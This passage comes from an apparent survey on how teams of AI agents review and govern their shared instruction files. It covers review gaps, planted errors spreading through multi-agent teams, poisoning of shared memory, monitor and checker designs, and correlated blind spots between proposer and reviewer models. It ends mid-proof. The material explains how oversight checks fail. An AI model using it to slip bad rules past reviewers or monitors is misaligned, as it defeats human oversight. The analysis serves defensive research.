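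Agents make a substantial share of the changes. Zarzycki found an AI tool's signature on 24.5% of 106,279 commits (saved changes) to these files. Many tools leave no signature, and a signature doesn't show which words the agent wrote.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied how such changes are reviewed in 2,870 pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can discuss before a project accepts them. About a third openly involved AI, and roughly 72% received no substantive review of the instruction file, meaning that no reviewer commented on its content, placement, naming or governance. The share among all changes may be higher, because the sample includes only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author. However, some of the files counted as unreviewed may have been read carefully by reviewers who had nothing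 to say.

In 69% of the pull requests, the instruction file came with other files, most often code, so reviewers had other things to look at. In 67%, the change to the instructions only added text, so reviewers had no earlier wording to compare it with. In 148 cases, an AI wrote the change and no human reviewed it.

AI reviewers don't seem ready to stand in for human ones. Yang and colleagues gave three coding agents the full repositories, and the agents raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,962 verified concerns that people had raised. They tended to miss instructions that were unnecessary, outdated or false. The study used each product's general review command, and a prompt focused on the instruction file might do better. Two people reviewing the same file would also raise only some of the same concerns, so these percentages understate how useful an AI review could be.

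Reviewing one file may not be enough either. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from different instruction files in the same repositories and found that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, a location-history app, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different tools for checking JavaScript formatting, so a reviewer who saw only one of the files would have no reason to object.

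### When agents draft faster than people can read

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, proposes a design in which "Agents propose; accountable humans dispose". Agents may record what they learn in a session but may not turn it into rules. Gholinejad reports no measured effect of the design, but his simple model of review capacity is useful. It concerns code changes based on outdated knowledge. With the share of bad drafts in place of the share of outdated ones, it becomes:

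bad rules accepted per day = b × r × (1 − ρ × d)

Here, *b* is the share of drafts that are bad, *r* is the number of drafts per day, and *d* is the chance that a person who reads a bad draft catches it. People can read *c* drafts a day, so the share they read, ρ, is 1 when *r* is at most *c*, and *c*/*r* when *r* is higher.

Suppose one draft in ten is bad, and the shop's reviewer can read ten drafts a day and catches 80% of the bad ones among them. With ten drafts a day, the shop accepts 0.1 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.2 bad rules per day, or one every five days. With fifty drafts a day, the reviewer reads only a fifth of them and the rest are accepted unread, so the shop accepts 0.1 × 50 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 4.2 bad rules per day, 21 times as many.

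This result depends on unread drafts taking effect. If the shop leaves them in a queue instead, it still accepts only 0.2 bad rules a day, but 40 drafts a day go unread. Gholinejad objects that limiting agents to the speed of human review gives up much of their ability. That loss is serious for code, which is often the product itself. A shop's agents can keep serving customers while a rule waits, so the loss there is mostly slower learning. But a growing queue may push the reviewer to approve drafts after a glance, which would lower d.

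### What to put in front of the reviewer

To judge a change well, the reviewer should see the exact words that the patch adds and removes, separate from any other work, along with the surrounding rules and a list of the agents that will read the new text. For the timeout patch, the display would show "wait for the order's status before charging again" crossed out and "charge again" in its place. The proposer might summarize this as "faster handling of payment timeouts", which is true but omits that agents would no longer wait for the order's status before charging again.

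The reviewer also needs evidence selected independently of the proposer. Somebody else, or a program the proposer can't alter, could look up the last twenty timeouts in the payment records. If the first charge had gone through in twelve of them, the reviewer would know that the rule was wrong without judging the proposer's reasoning. Another model's approval is a weaker substitute, since PROCTOR's Teacher approved six patches that later lowered the pass rate. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reports that extra AI reviewers and monitors were useful but that their outputs could not serve as ground truth. The study covers one operator on one platform. The clearest failures involved things the operator couldn't easily see, such as backups and automatic recovery, so a shop that relies on rollback should test it before a rollback is needed.

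The record should still include the proposer's reasons, because without them it is hard for a later reader to tell whether a rule is still needed. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of instructions give no reason. Showing the reviewer the change and the independent evidence before the proposer's explanation might reduce anchoring, though none of these studies tested that order.

Finally, a change must wait long enough for monitoring to finish before it takes effect. If monitoring takes 30 minutes, a one-hour delay gives the monitor time to report on the session that produced the new rule. If nobody responds during the delay, the change should be rejected or the delay extended. Removing a rule shouldn't require the same delay. Carlucci and colleagues noticed that published frameworks name someone who can approve a temporary deployment before an audit is complete, but nobody who can scale a deployment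 back. A reviewer of shared instructions needs both powers. If the reviewer can approve an instruction such as "charge again" but must ask another team to withdraw it, customers will keep paying twice until that team acts.

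## Experiments on how one agent's errors spread through a team

Until someone withdraws a bad rule, its effects can reach agents that never read it. If a payment agent follows a rule to "charge again" and reports only that the order has gone through, the agent that emails the customer has no reason to mention a second charge. How far the mistake spreads depends on which agents read each other's messages and whether anything checks those messages first.

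### One faulty agent in a chain, a flat team or a hierarchy

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared three team structures. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In a flat team, all the agents exchange messages. In a hierarchical team, an agent at the top draws on the work of agents below it, which can also talk to each other.

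The researchers ran two existing systems for each structure, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Four of the six systems wrote short programs, solved arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translated ambiguous sentences and judged chatbot answers. The other two only wrote programs. In each test, the researchers changed one agent's role description or altered its messages to introduce mistakes that were hard to notice, and they did not warn its teammates.

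| Structure | Faulty agent | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The coder | 23.7% |
| Flat | The assistant or programmer | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | A debater or solver | 5.5% |

The evidence that chains are fragile is stronger than the evidence that hierarchies beat flat teams. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchical teams, with drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors, which average about the same as the drop for flat teams. The systems also differ in more than structure. In the hierarchical ones, several agents worked on the same subtask, so the agent at the top could compare a faulty answer with others. Huang and colleagues credit this for the smaller drop. If they are right, the protection comes from duplicated work, and a hierarchy in which each agent has a different job might not have it.

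Scores fell most for programs, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 9.9% for arithmetic, 5.4% for judging answers and 4.7% for translation. Mistakes in what a program did lowered scores more than syntax mistakes, which other agents found more easily. "Charge again" is the kind of mistake that is harder to find, because its form is correct.

Obvious errors sometimes helped. In one case, an agent noticed a planted bug and asked for a correction, and the coder also fixed an older bug nearby. The debate system's score for judging answers rose by up to 12.1% when the researchers altered a debater's messages.

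One small test, run on two systems, comes closer to the problem of shared instructions because it made the agent that directs the others faulty. In one system, the programming score was 25.3 with a faulty director and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In the other, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. The gaps amount to seven or eight of 164 programming problems. They fit the idea that bad instructions do more harm than bad work, though two comparisons can't establish it.

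Teams using a better model were hardly more resistant to errors. When the researchers altered messages directly, scores fell by 12.1% with GPT-3.5 and 11.3% with GPT-4o. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a position paper from 2026, reports that large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracks the share of agents that have adopted one planted error after each message. This shows how the error spreads through a team, which final scores don't. In chain workflows, the share rises in steps as each agent reads the previous agent's message. The paper's model makes an agent more likely to adopt the error if several neighbours already have. For example, if each neighbour has a 20% chance of convincing the agent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is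 1 − 0.8³ = 49%, even if all three copied the error from the same message.

### Giving agents the job of checking

Huang and colleagues also tested two remedies. The "Challenger" adds a sentence to every role description allowing the agent to dispute what it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects the errors it finds. The table gives programming scores for Self-collaboration, a linear team of analyst, coder and tester.

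| Safeguard | No faulty agent | Faulty role description | Altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a recovery of up to 96.4%, comes from the middle column, where the faulty agent lowered the team's score by 32.9 points and the two safeguards together restored 31.7 of them. With altered messages, the safeguards restored 93% of the loss.

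Most of this recovery didn't require a new role. The Challenger only changed what existing agents were free to say, and it did better than the Inspector when the errors came from altered messages, but worse when they came from a faulty role description. Both gaps are about six or seven problems, so neither remedy is clearly better. The Inspector also rewrites the messages it judges. The researchers didn't try a version that could report an error but had to leave the correction to another agent, which would have tested the separation of observing from proposing.

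### What "error amplification" measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied mistakes that agents made on their own, rather than mistakes planted by researchers. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, using the same tools and prompts and matched computing budgets. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft and software repair.

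In independent teams, agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, an orchestrator divided the work, checked the results and combined them. In decentralized teams, agents debated until they agreed. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, but their agents also exchanged some messages directly.

The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. This sounds as if independent teams failed 17 times as often as one agent, which is impossible, because the single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks. Kim and colleagues define two measures with similar names:

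- task-level amplification = the team's failure rate / the single agent's failure rate
- trace-level amplification = the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in the record of each run

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level. In the table, the failure ratio follows from the overall success rates.

| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure ratio | Trace-level amplification |
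|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above most of these ratios, perhaps because they average differently. Either way, independent teams failed roughly a fifth more often than a single agent, while the other teams failed about as often as a single agent.

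A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also shows that 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. Suppose *n* agents each do a separate subtask, each fails with probability *p*, and one uncaught error spoils the result. The team then fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than *n* times *p*, so a team of three or four independent agents can fail at most three or four times as often as one agent. For example, if three agents each fail 10% of the time, the team fails 27.1% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one agent.

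In the study's regression, trace-level amplification also did little to explain which arrangements succeeded, with a small and non-significant direct effect (p = 0.658). Kim and colleagues think efficiency and overhead explain the differences better. But the regression uses one amplification value per team structure for all six benchmarks, so it may not be able to separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between structures.

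Centralized teams outscored independent ones on five of the six benchmarks, which is better evidence for a central check. Teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than the single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. Central coordination especially reduced omissions of facts the team had already established, which were at 8.3% in centralized teams and 24.1% in independent ones on the study's scale. But hybrid teams added errors of their own, with misread messages and conflicting assignments at 12.4%.

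Centralized teams made fewer factual errors, but they did not always finish more tasks. They succeeded on 63.1% of the financial tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, but on only 28.2% of the planning tasks, compared with 56.8% for a single agent. They also needed 27.7 turns per task, while a single agent needed 7.2, and under a fixed budget the extra turns leave less for the work itself. A central check is therefore a poor choice when each step depends closely on the one before and a single agent could keep track of them all.

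### Checking messages and steps while a task runs

Newer systems check the work between steps. *AgentDropoutV2* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares each message with descriptions of past failures before any teammate reads it. *MAS-Gate* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, the Editor, to read the run so far after each step and decide whether to intervene. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) saves money by letting ordinary code decide when to call a model called SupervisorAgent.

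| System | What it watches | What it may change | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDropoutV2 | Every message | Sends the message back for up to three retries, then discards it | Average maths score rose from 48.95 to 55.25 |
| MAS-Gate | Every finished step, with the plan and all outputs so far | Once per run: repeats a step or an earlier one, adds a note, guides a later step or inserts a new one | Average of 47.87 on six benchmarks, compared with 44.16 for the best rival method |
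| SupervisorAgent | Explicit errors, repetitive actions and very long tool results | Adds advice, replaces what the agent reads with a corrected version, or orders a check | 29.68% fewer tokens on GAIA, success rate unchanged at 50.91% |

Unusually, AgentDropoutV2 has its checking model explain what is wrong with a message but leaves the rewriting to the agent that wrote it. If too few messages survive, the team starts the task again. The gain of 6.3 points is an average over nine problem sets of very different sizes, and about three quarters of it comes from three small competition sets. On the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each, the team solved four more problems on one and five more on the other. On GSM8K, a much larger set of school-level problems, it gained 0.4 points. A general instruction to look for faulty logic, without the descriptions of past failures, produced about half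 of the average gain.

MAS-Gate's result shows how easily a checker can do harm. The same team with no Editor averaged about 44.6 on the six benchmarks, so the trained Editor added 3.3 points. When the researchers gave the Editor's job to two general models without training them for it, the averages were 33.5 and 34.1, some ten points worse than leaving the team alone. Those models may have interrupted runs that were going well. Training discourages this by comparing each edited run with an unedited run of the same task:

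reward = change in task result + β × change in average step impact − λ × cost of the intervention

Doing nothing earns zero, so an edit pays off only if it improves the run by more than it costs. The numbers β and λ set how much the last two terms count. A step's impact comes from a second formula:

impact = utility × (1 + strength)

Utility is positive if the step's output raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and negative if the output lowers it. Strength grows when later steps repeat the output's content and when many other steps depend on those later steps. A false claim gets a mildly negative score if nobody uses it and a much worse one if half the team builds on it. The formula can count agreement as influence when two agents reach the same conclusion separately.

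MAS-Gate also measured how well models do the observer's job of finding the decisive error in a failed run. Five models were given the whole transcript and the correct answer, and they named the right step in 21.2% to 40.8% of cases. Adding a list of suspicious steps, ranked by the impact formula, changed these results by −1.1 to +5.4 percentage points. An observer in a working system usually lacks the correct answer, so many of the diagnoses that proposers receive are likely to blame the wrong step.

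SupervisorAgent's benefit is lower cost. On GAIA, it solved two more of the hardest tasks but two fewer of the medium-difficulty ones. Its filter responds to visible trouble, such as a crashed program or an agent scrolling through page after page. A payment agent that charges a card twice without reporting a problem doesn't trigger the filter, so the supervising model might never look at its message. The supervising model can also replace what an agent reads, which is risky because the agent can't compare a mistaken correction with the original.

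### Why correcting messages doesn't repair a shared rule

Correcting a message protects only the task in progress. Suppose the online shop adds a checker that catches 80% of the double charges before they go out. With 100 timeouts a day, the line "charge again" still causes 20 double charges and 80 corrections every day until it is removed from the shared file.

The checker may catch far less than 80%. AgentDropoutV2's checking model judges a message against the agent's role and the text that agent received. If that text includes "charge again", a second charge looks correct. A checker needs a standard outside the shared file, such as the payment record, to detect that the rule itself is wrong.

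AgentDropoutV2's descriptions of past failures are also a kind of shared instruction. A false description would lead the checker to reject good messages on every task where it was retrieved. Wang and colleagues limited this risk by writing the list in advance from training problems with known answers. A system that added to the list while it worked would need to put new descriptions through the same gate as any other rule.

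Frequent corrections could still help repair the rules. If a checker sends back the same kind of message dozens of times a day, an observer can report the pattern and a proposer can look for the rule that causes it. None of the three systems does this automatically.

### False entries in a shared memory

Several experiments track how errors enter text that agents keep. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) compares rules for deciding which claims enter a memory that several agents read. The table totals one set of its results across 60 basic set-ups. "Damage" is the benchmark's count of harm from false claims.

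| Rule for admitting a claim | Damage | False entries | True entries | False share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all memories private | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Share everything | 145 | 307 | 596 | 34% |
| Majority vote | 140 | 32 | 56 | 36% |
| A model judges each claim | 72 | 48 | 160 | 23% |

The vote removed nine in ten false entries but barely reduced the damage. It also removed nine in ten true entries, so the memory became smaller without becoming more accurate. Some of the reduction in entries may come from merging repeated claims. The judge let in more false entries than the vote but halved the damage. This suggests that the number of false entries is a poor measure of harm, since one is enough to cause damage if every agent reads it and acts on it.

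Keeping memories private is the strictest limit on writing, and it stopped all the damage by stopping all the sharing.

The benchmark also tested false claims that appeared in two sources, one copied from the other. When the copy was word for word, damage was 8 with the judge, compared with 40 when agents shared everything. Damage with the judge rose to 16 when the copy was reworded, and to 32 when the reworded copy was also labeled as authoritative. A record of where a claim came from can therefore mislead a judge that trusts the label without checking whether it is justified.

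The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) summarises two further results. Men and colleagues (2024) found that harmful content spread more readily through shared memory than through separate memories. Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an evaluator's bias, once stored with past runs, carried over to later agents that read those runs. They found no level of contamination low enough to be safe, even with an ideal procedure for consolidating the memory. This result is directly relevant to systems like ACE, whose playbook depends on one model's verdicts about earlier runs.

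None of these experiments isolates the effect of separating observers from proposers. The memory benchmark varies only how claims are admitted, and the team experiments change who talks to whom or add a checker that can also intervene. The results support checking content before other agents read it, but they don't show whether the instance that finds a problem should be barred from drafting the new rule.

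Provenance records, which show who wrote an entry and what it came from, have been accurate in tests, but their effect on the spread of errors is still unmeasured. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), all 50 tested chains of four linked entries were complete and named the right writers. Once someone notices a bad entry, such a record can shorten the search for everything derived from it.

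The same system's limits on reading were less dependable. Requests with an organisation-wide key and an entry's identifier returned all 164 entries that should have been out of scope, and searches by meaning leaked such entries in 43.9% of 164 tests. An organisation that relies on scope to keep a doubtful rule from most of its agents would have to test every way an agent can read the store.

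## Proposers and reviewers built on the same model

The main objection to role separation is that a proposer and a reviewer built on the same model may make the same mistake. Checking a rule before other agents read it helps only if the reviewer detects the error. In both ACE and PROCTOR, the instance that drafts a change and the one that judges it or its evidence come from the same model or model family. Permissions can stop a proposer from applying its own draft, but if both instances wrongly treat a timeout as a failed payment, the reviewer will approve "charge again" and the applier will write it into the shared file.

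### The miss rate that matters

Let *e* be the probability that a proposal is bad. With one reviewer and no other gate,

share of proposals that are bad and pass = e × P(reviewer misses the error | proposer made it)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second factor is the reviewer's miss rate on this proposer's errors, which can be much higher than its miss rate on errors in general.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of proposals are bad. If the reviewer misses 10% of the bad proposals, 1% of all proposals will be bad and still pass. If the reviewer shares most of the beliefs that led to the proposer's errors and misses 60% of the bad proposals, that rises to 6%. At ten proposals a day, this would mean an average of six bad rules every ten days instead of one.

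Engineers can easily measure the wrong miss rate if they test the reviewer on errors they invented. They may find a rate of 10% and never learn that it is 60% on the drafts the reviewer will see. Han (2026) therefore argues, in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, that tests of a checker should use the generating model's own errors.

Han's theory also explains why adding reviewers may not help. Suppose the 60% has two sources. Half of the bad drafts contain an error that this model never recognises, and each reviewer misses 20% of the other half, independently of the others. If every reviewer must approve a draft, these shares of all proposals are bad and pass:

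| Reviewers | If all misses were independent | With the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A second reviewer built on the same model catches a few more bad drafts, but further reviewers on that model would catch almost nothing more. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, so the size of the blind spot in a real system has to be measured.

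### Reviewers judging their own model's errors

The closest measurement of this miss rate comes from medical imaging. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about scans, then asked a fresh instance of the same model whether each answer was correct. On average, the fresh instances accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing the errors were, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when its own model had made the error. A judge that would accept a wrong answer half the time from another model would therefore accept it about 70% to 90% of the time from its own. Hiding the answer and having the model answer the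 question again from scratch didn't solve the problem, because it repeated the original error, or gave a compatible answer, in 79.0% of cases.

The 71% figure probably doesn't apply to written rules, because five of the six models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. The difference between a model's own errors and other models' errors is more relevant, and it appeared in all six.

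Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in text in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much a checker helps as the share of correct solutions among those it accepted minus the share among all solutions. Checkers from a different model family helped most, and models checking their own solutions helped least. The more closely a checker's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more often it accepted wrong ones.

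Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already do this while solving a problem, as Qwen3 models did in 96% of their outputs. If so, a reviewer built on the same model mostly repeats a check the proposer has already made.

A reviewer can also favor a draft because it reads like its own writing, even if the two models don't share an error. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families choose between answers from those families, with no model judging its own text. To separate favoritism from quality, they compared how much support an answer received from its own family's judge and from the other judges. The own-family judge gave 6.7 points more support on average, and support was higher for all four families. Judges could more easily predict text from their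 own family, which accounted statistically for much of the effect. A bias of this size could decide a close choice between two drafts, but it is much too small to explain a 60% miss rate.

### Mistakes that different models share

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using a different model as the reviewer may not remove shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on three datasets. For the two multiple-choice datasets, it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

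| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings were also correlated. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but only by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm once other factors were held constant. More accurate models agreed more even if they had different makers and architectures. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public source connects the two models. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors.

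These agreement rates leave out the questions the second model answered correctly, so they don't measure how often a reviewer would miss an error. They matter for review because a judge tends to mark a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the resulting scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

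Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities that the models assign to each possible answer. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions, and always certain of their answers, would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3 = 81.3% of them. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) = 0.46, where 0 means no more alike than chance and 1 means identical.

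Nine judge models then marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. That figure overstates the bias, because more accurate models tend to resemble the judges and also deserve higher marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge passed 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

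Among 130 models, errors also became more similar as accuracy rose, even between models from different developers. Goel and colleagues note that their results are correlational and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. Two models may make the same error on such a question partly because one wrong option looks plausible, whereas a proposer writing a rule from scratch isn't given options.

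### Review panels with several models

Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

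These figures allow a rough estimate of the conditional miss rate. If two judges have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(second is wrong | first is wrong) = p + ρ × (1 − p)

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.56, the result is about 0.60, so a judge that is wrong on 8% of pairs overall would be wrong on about 60% of the pairs that another of these judges got wrong. The judges were choosing between finished responses, not reviewing rules, but the estimate shows that a 60% miss rate is plausible even for models from three different companies.

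The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. However, the open-weight judges were wrong on about a third of the pairs, so the same kind of calculation suggests that an open-weight judge would still miss a little under half of a frontier judge's errors. It would also reject about a third of the frontier judge's correct choices. Adding such a reviewer would therefore block more bad rules, but also many good ones.

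Researchers often summarise this dependence as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three frontier judges provided 1.4 effective votes. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges provided 3.8, but more effective votes didn't always mean better decisions. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time on this test, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges. On a second set, which was much harder for the frontier judges, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

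Other panels have similarly few effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models provided about 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people, so on ambiguous items the models may only have sided with a minority. The panel scored 72.0%, hardly better than its best single judge at 71.8%, and it did worse than the best judge on two other datasets.

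*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a better result for a panel that validated product labels for online shops. The panel's 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

### Fresh context compared with a different model

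*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two remedies directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 samples of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. Reviewers searched for the 150 errors. The table gives their F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors they found with the share of their findings that matched a planted error.

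| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same model, same session | 27.1 |
| Same model, same session, second pass | 21.7 |
| Same model, fresh session | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1 |

The last four reviewers saw only the finished work, not the original request. Only the second pass differed significantly from the fresh session. An earlier paper by Song, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), argued that separating writing from review catches more errors. After Song excluded a run of uncertain origin, the fresh session's advantage over the same session was 1.5 points and no longer significant. However, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) provides other evidence for a fresh context. It found that models often leave errors in their own output that they correct when someone else appears to have made them.

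Combining reviews from different models made a clearer difference. Two fresh-session reviews by the original model found 64 of the 150 errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, still missing 65. But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The gain may therefore come more from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than from its being a different model.

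The original model in a fresh session scored highest on code, but on tutorials every version of the different-model review beat every version of the same-model review. This is encouraging for using a different model to review playbooks, which are closer to tutorials than to code.

The experiment has a single author, Song, who used an automatic program to match findings to errors and could not check the same-model records against raw output. The errors were also planted. A model may recognise a planted error more easily than one that comes from its own false belief, so the results don't measure the conditional miss rate directly.

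### What separation achieves with a single model

Two instances with the same weights can still behave differently if they receive different information or tasks. Suppose a customer's message in a transcript claims that the shop's policy is to charge again after every timeout. A proposer that reads the transcript may believe it. A reviewer that receives only the draft and the payment records won't see the customer's claim unless the proposer repeats it in its explanation.

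Changing the reviewer's prompt can also help. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well models find flaws in written reasoning. The models detected 31% of omitted steps with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the types of error, and they wrongly flagged 20% of sound reasoning with either prompt. With a prompt aimed only at omissions, they detected 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

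Jin and colleagues replaced the general question "Is this answer correct?" with a narrow observation. One instance answers the question without seeing the first answer, and the system works out what visible detail would distinguish the two answers. A fresh instance then describes that detail without knowing either answer, and a final step decides which answer the description supports. The method uses one model throughout, and it accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that only hid the answer.

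The shop could check its last twenty timeouts this way by having an instance that has never seen "charge again" list the successful charges for each order. The instance might misread a record, but it can count charges even if it is wrong about how timeouts work.

Permissions also stop a proposer from skipping review, however confidently it judges its rule to be urgent, and even if every instance shares the same weights. But they don't protect against a bad draft that the reviewer mistakenly judges to be good, because once the reviewer approves it, the applier is supposed to write it into the shared instructions.

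### When to use another model and when to measure

The table shows which remedy is likely to work against each source of error. These pairings are inferred from the studies, none of which tested all the remedies together.

| Source of the bad draft | Fresh instance of the same model | Different model | Outside measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip the model wouldn't repeat | Often catches it | Often catches it | Catches it if the cases cover it |
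| A misleading message in a transcript | Helps if the instance never reads it | Helps if the model never reads it | Catches it if the cases cover it |
| A false belief particular to one model family | Rarely catches it | Often catches it | Catches it if the cases cover it |
| A false belief most models share | Rarely catches it | Rarely catches it | Catches it if the cases cover it |

An outside measurement is a result that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as a payment record or a test with a known answer. The tests behind PROCTOR's six reversions were outside measurements.

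The choice of remedy also depends partly on the type of claim. Lu and colleagues found that checkers helped more with maths and logic puzzles than with questions of fact. A completed sudoku contains everything needed to check it, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it. Another model could therefore catch a rule that contradicts itself or adds up a refund wrongly. Whether the payment service completes a charge after a timeout is a fact about one service, and no number of models can settle it without looking at the records.

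The shop can also measure its own conditional miss rate by testing a random sample of drafts before review and giving the bad ones to each candidate reviewer. With twenty bad drafts, a reviewer with a 10% miss rate would approve about two, and one with a 60% miss rate about twelve. Testing only approved drafts wouldn't work, because the reviewer has already missed every bad draft among them.

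## What an automatic gate cannot guarantee

Measuring reviewers against payment records can reduce how often bad rules get through, but it cannot produce an automatic gate that is right about every possible change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this limit for systems that propose changes to themselves and let a program decide which to keep. The proof uses almost no mathematics.

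They treat an agent as a program, made up of the model, its prompt and the code around it. On this view, changing a line of the shared instructions replaces the current program p with a candidate q. A score J measures how well a program really performs, including on tasks that nobody has tested, so there may be no way to calculate it. The gate V reads both programs and returns 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. V must always halt, which means that it reaches a verdict in finite time on any pair of programs. Two more properties would make it a perfect gate:

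- soundness: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p)
- completeness: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1

A sound gate accepts only changes that improve the system, and a complete gate accepts every change that does. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete. The first theorem is that no gate that always halts can be both sound and complete for all programs.

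### A candidate that makes either verdict wrong

In the proof, a program scores 1 if it halts and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a gate V always halts and is both sound and complete.

1. Let the current program p be one that prints 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate q that runs V on the proposal to replace p with q. If V accepts, q prints 0. If V rejects, q prints 1.
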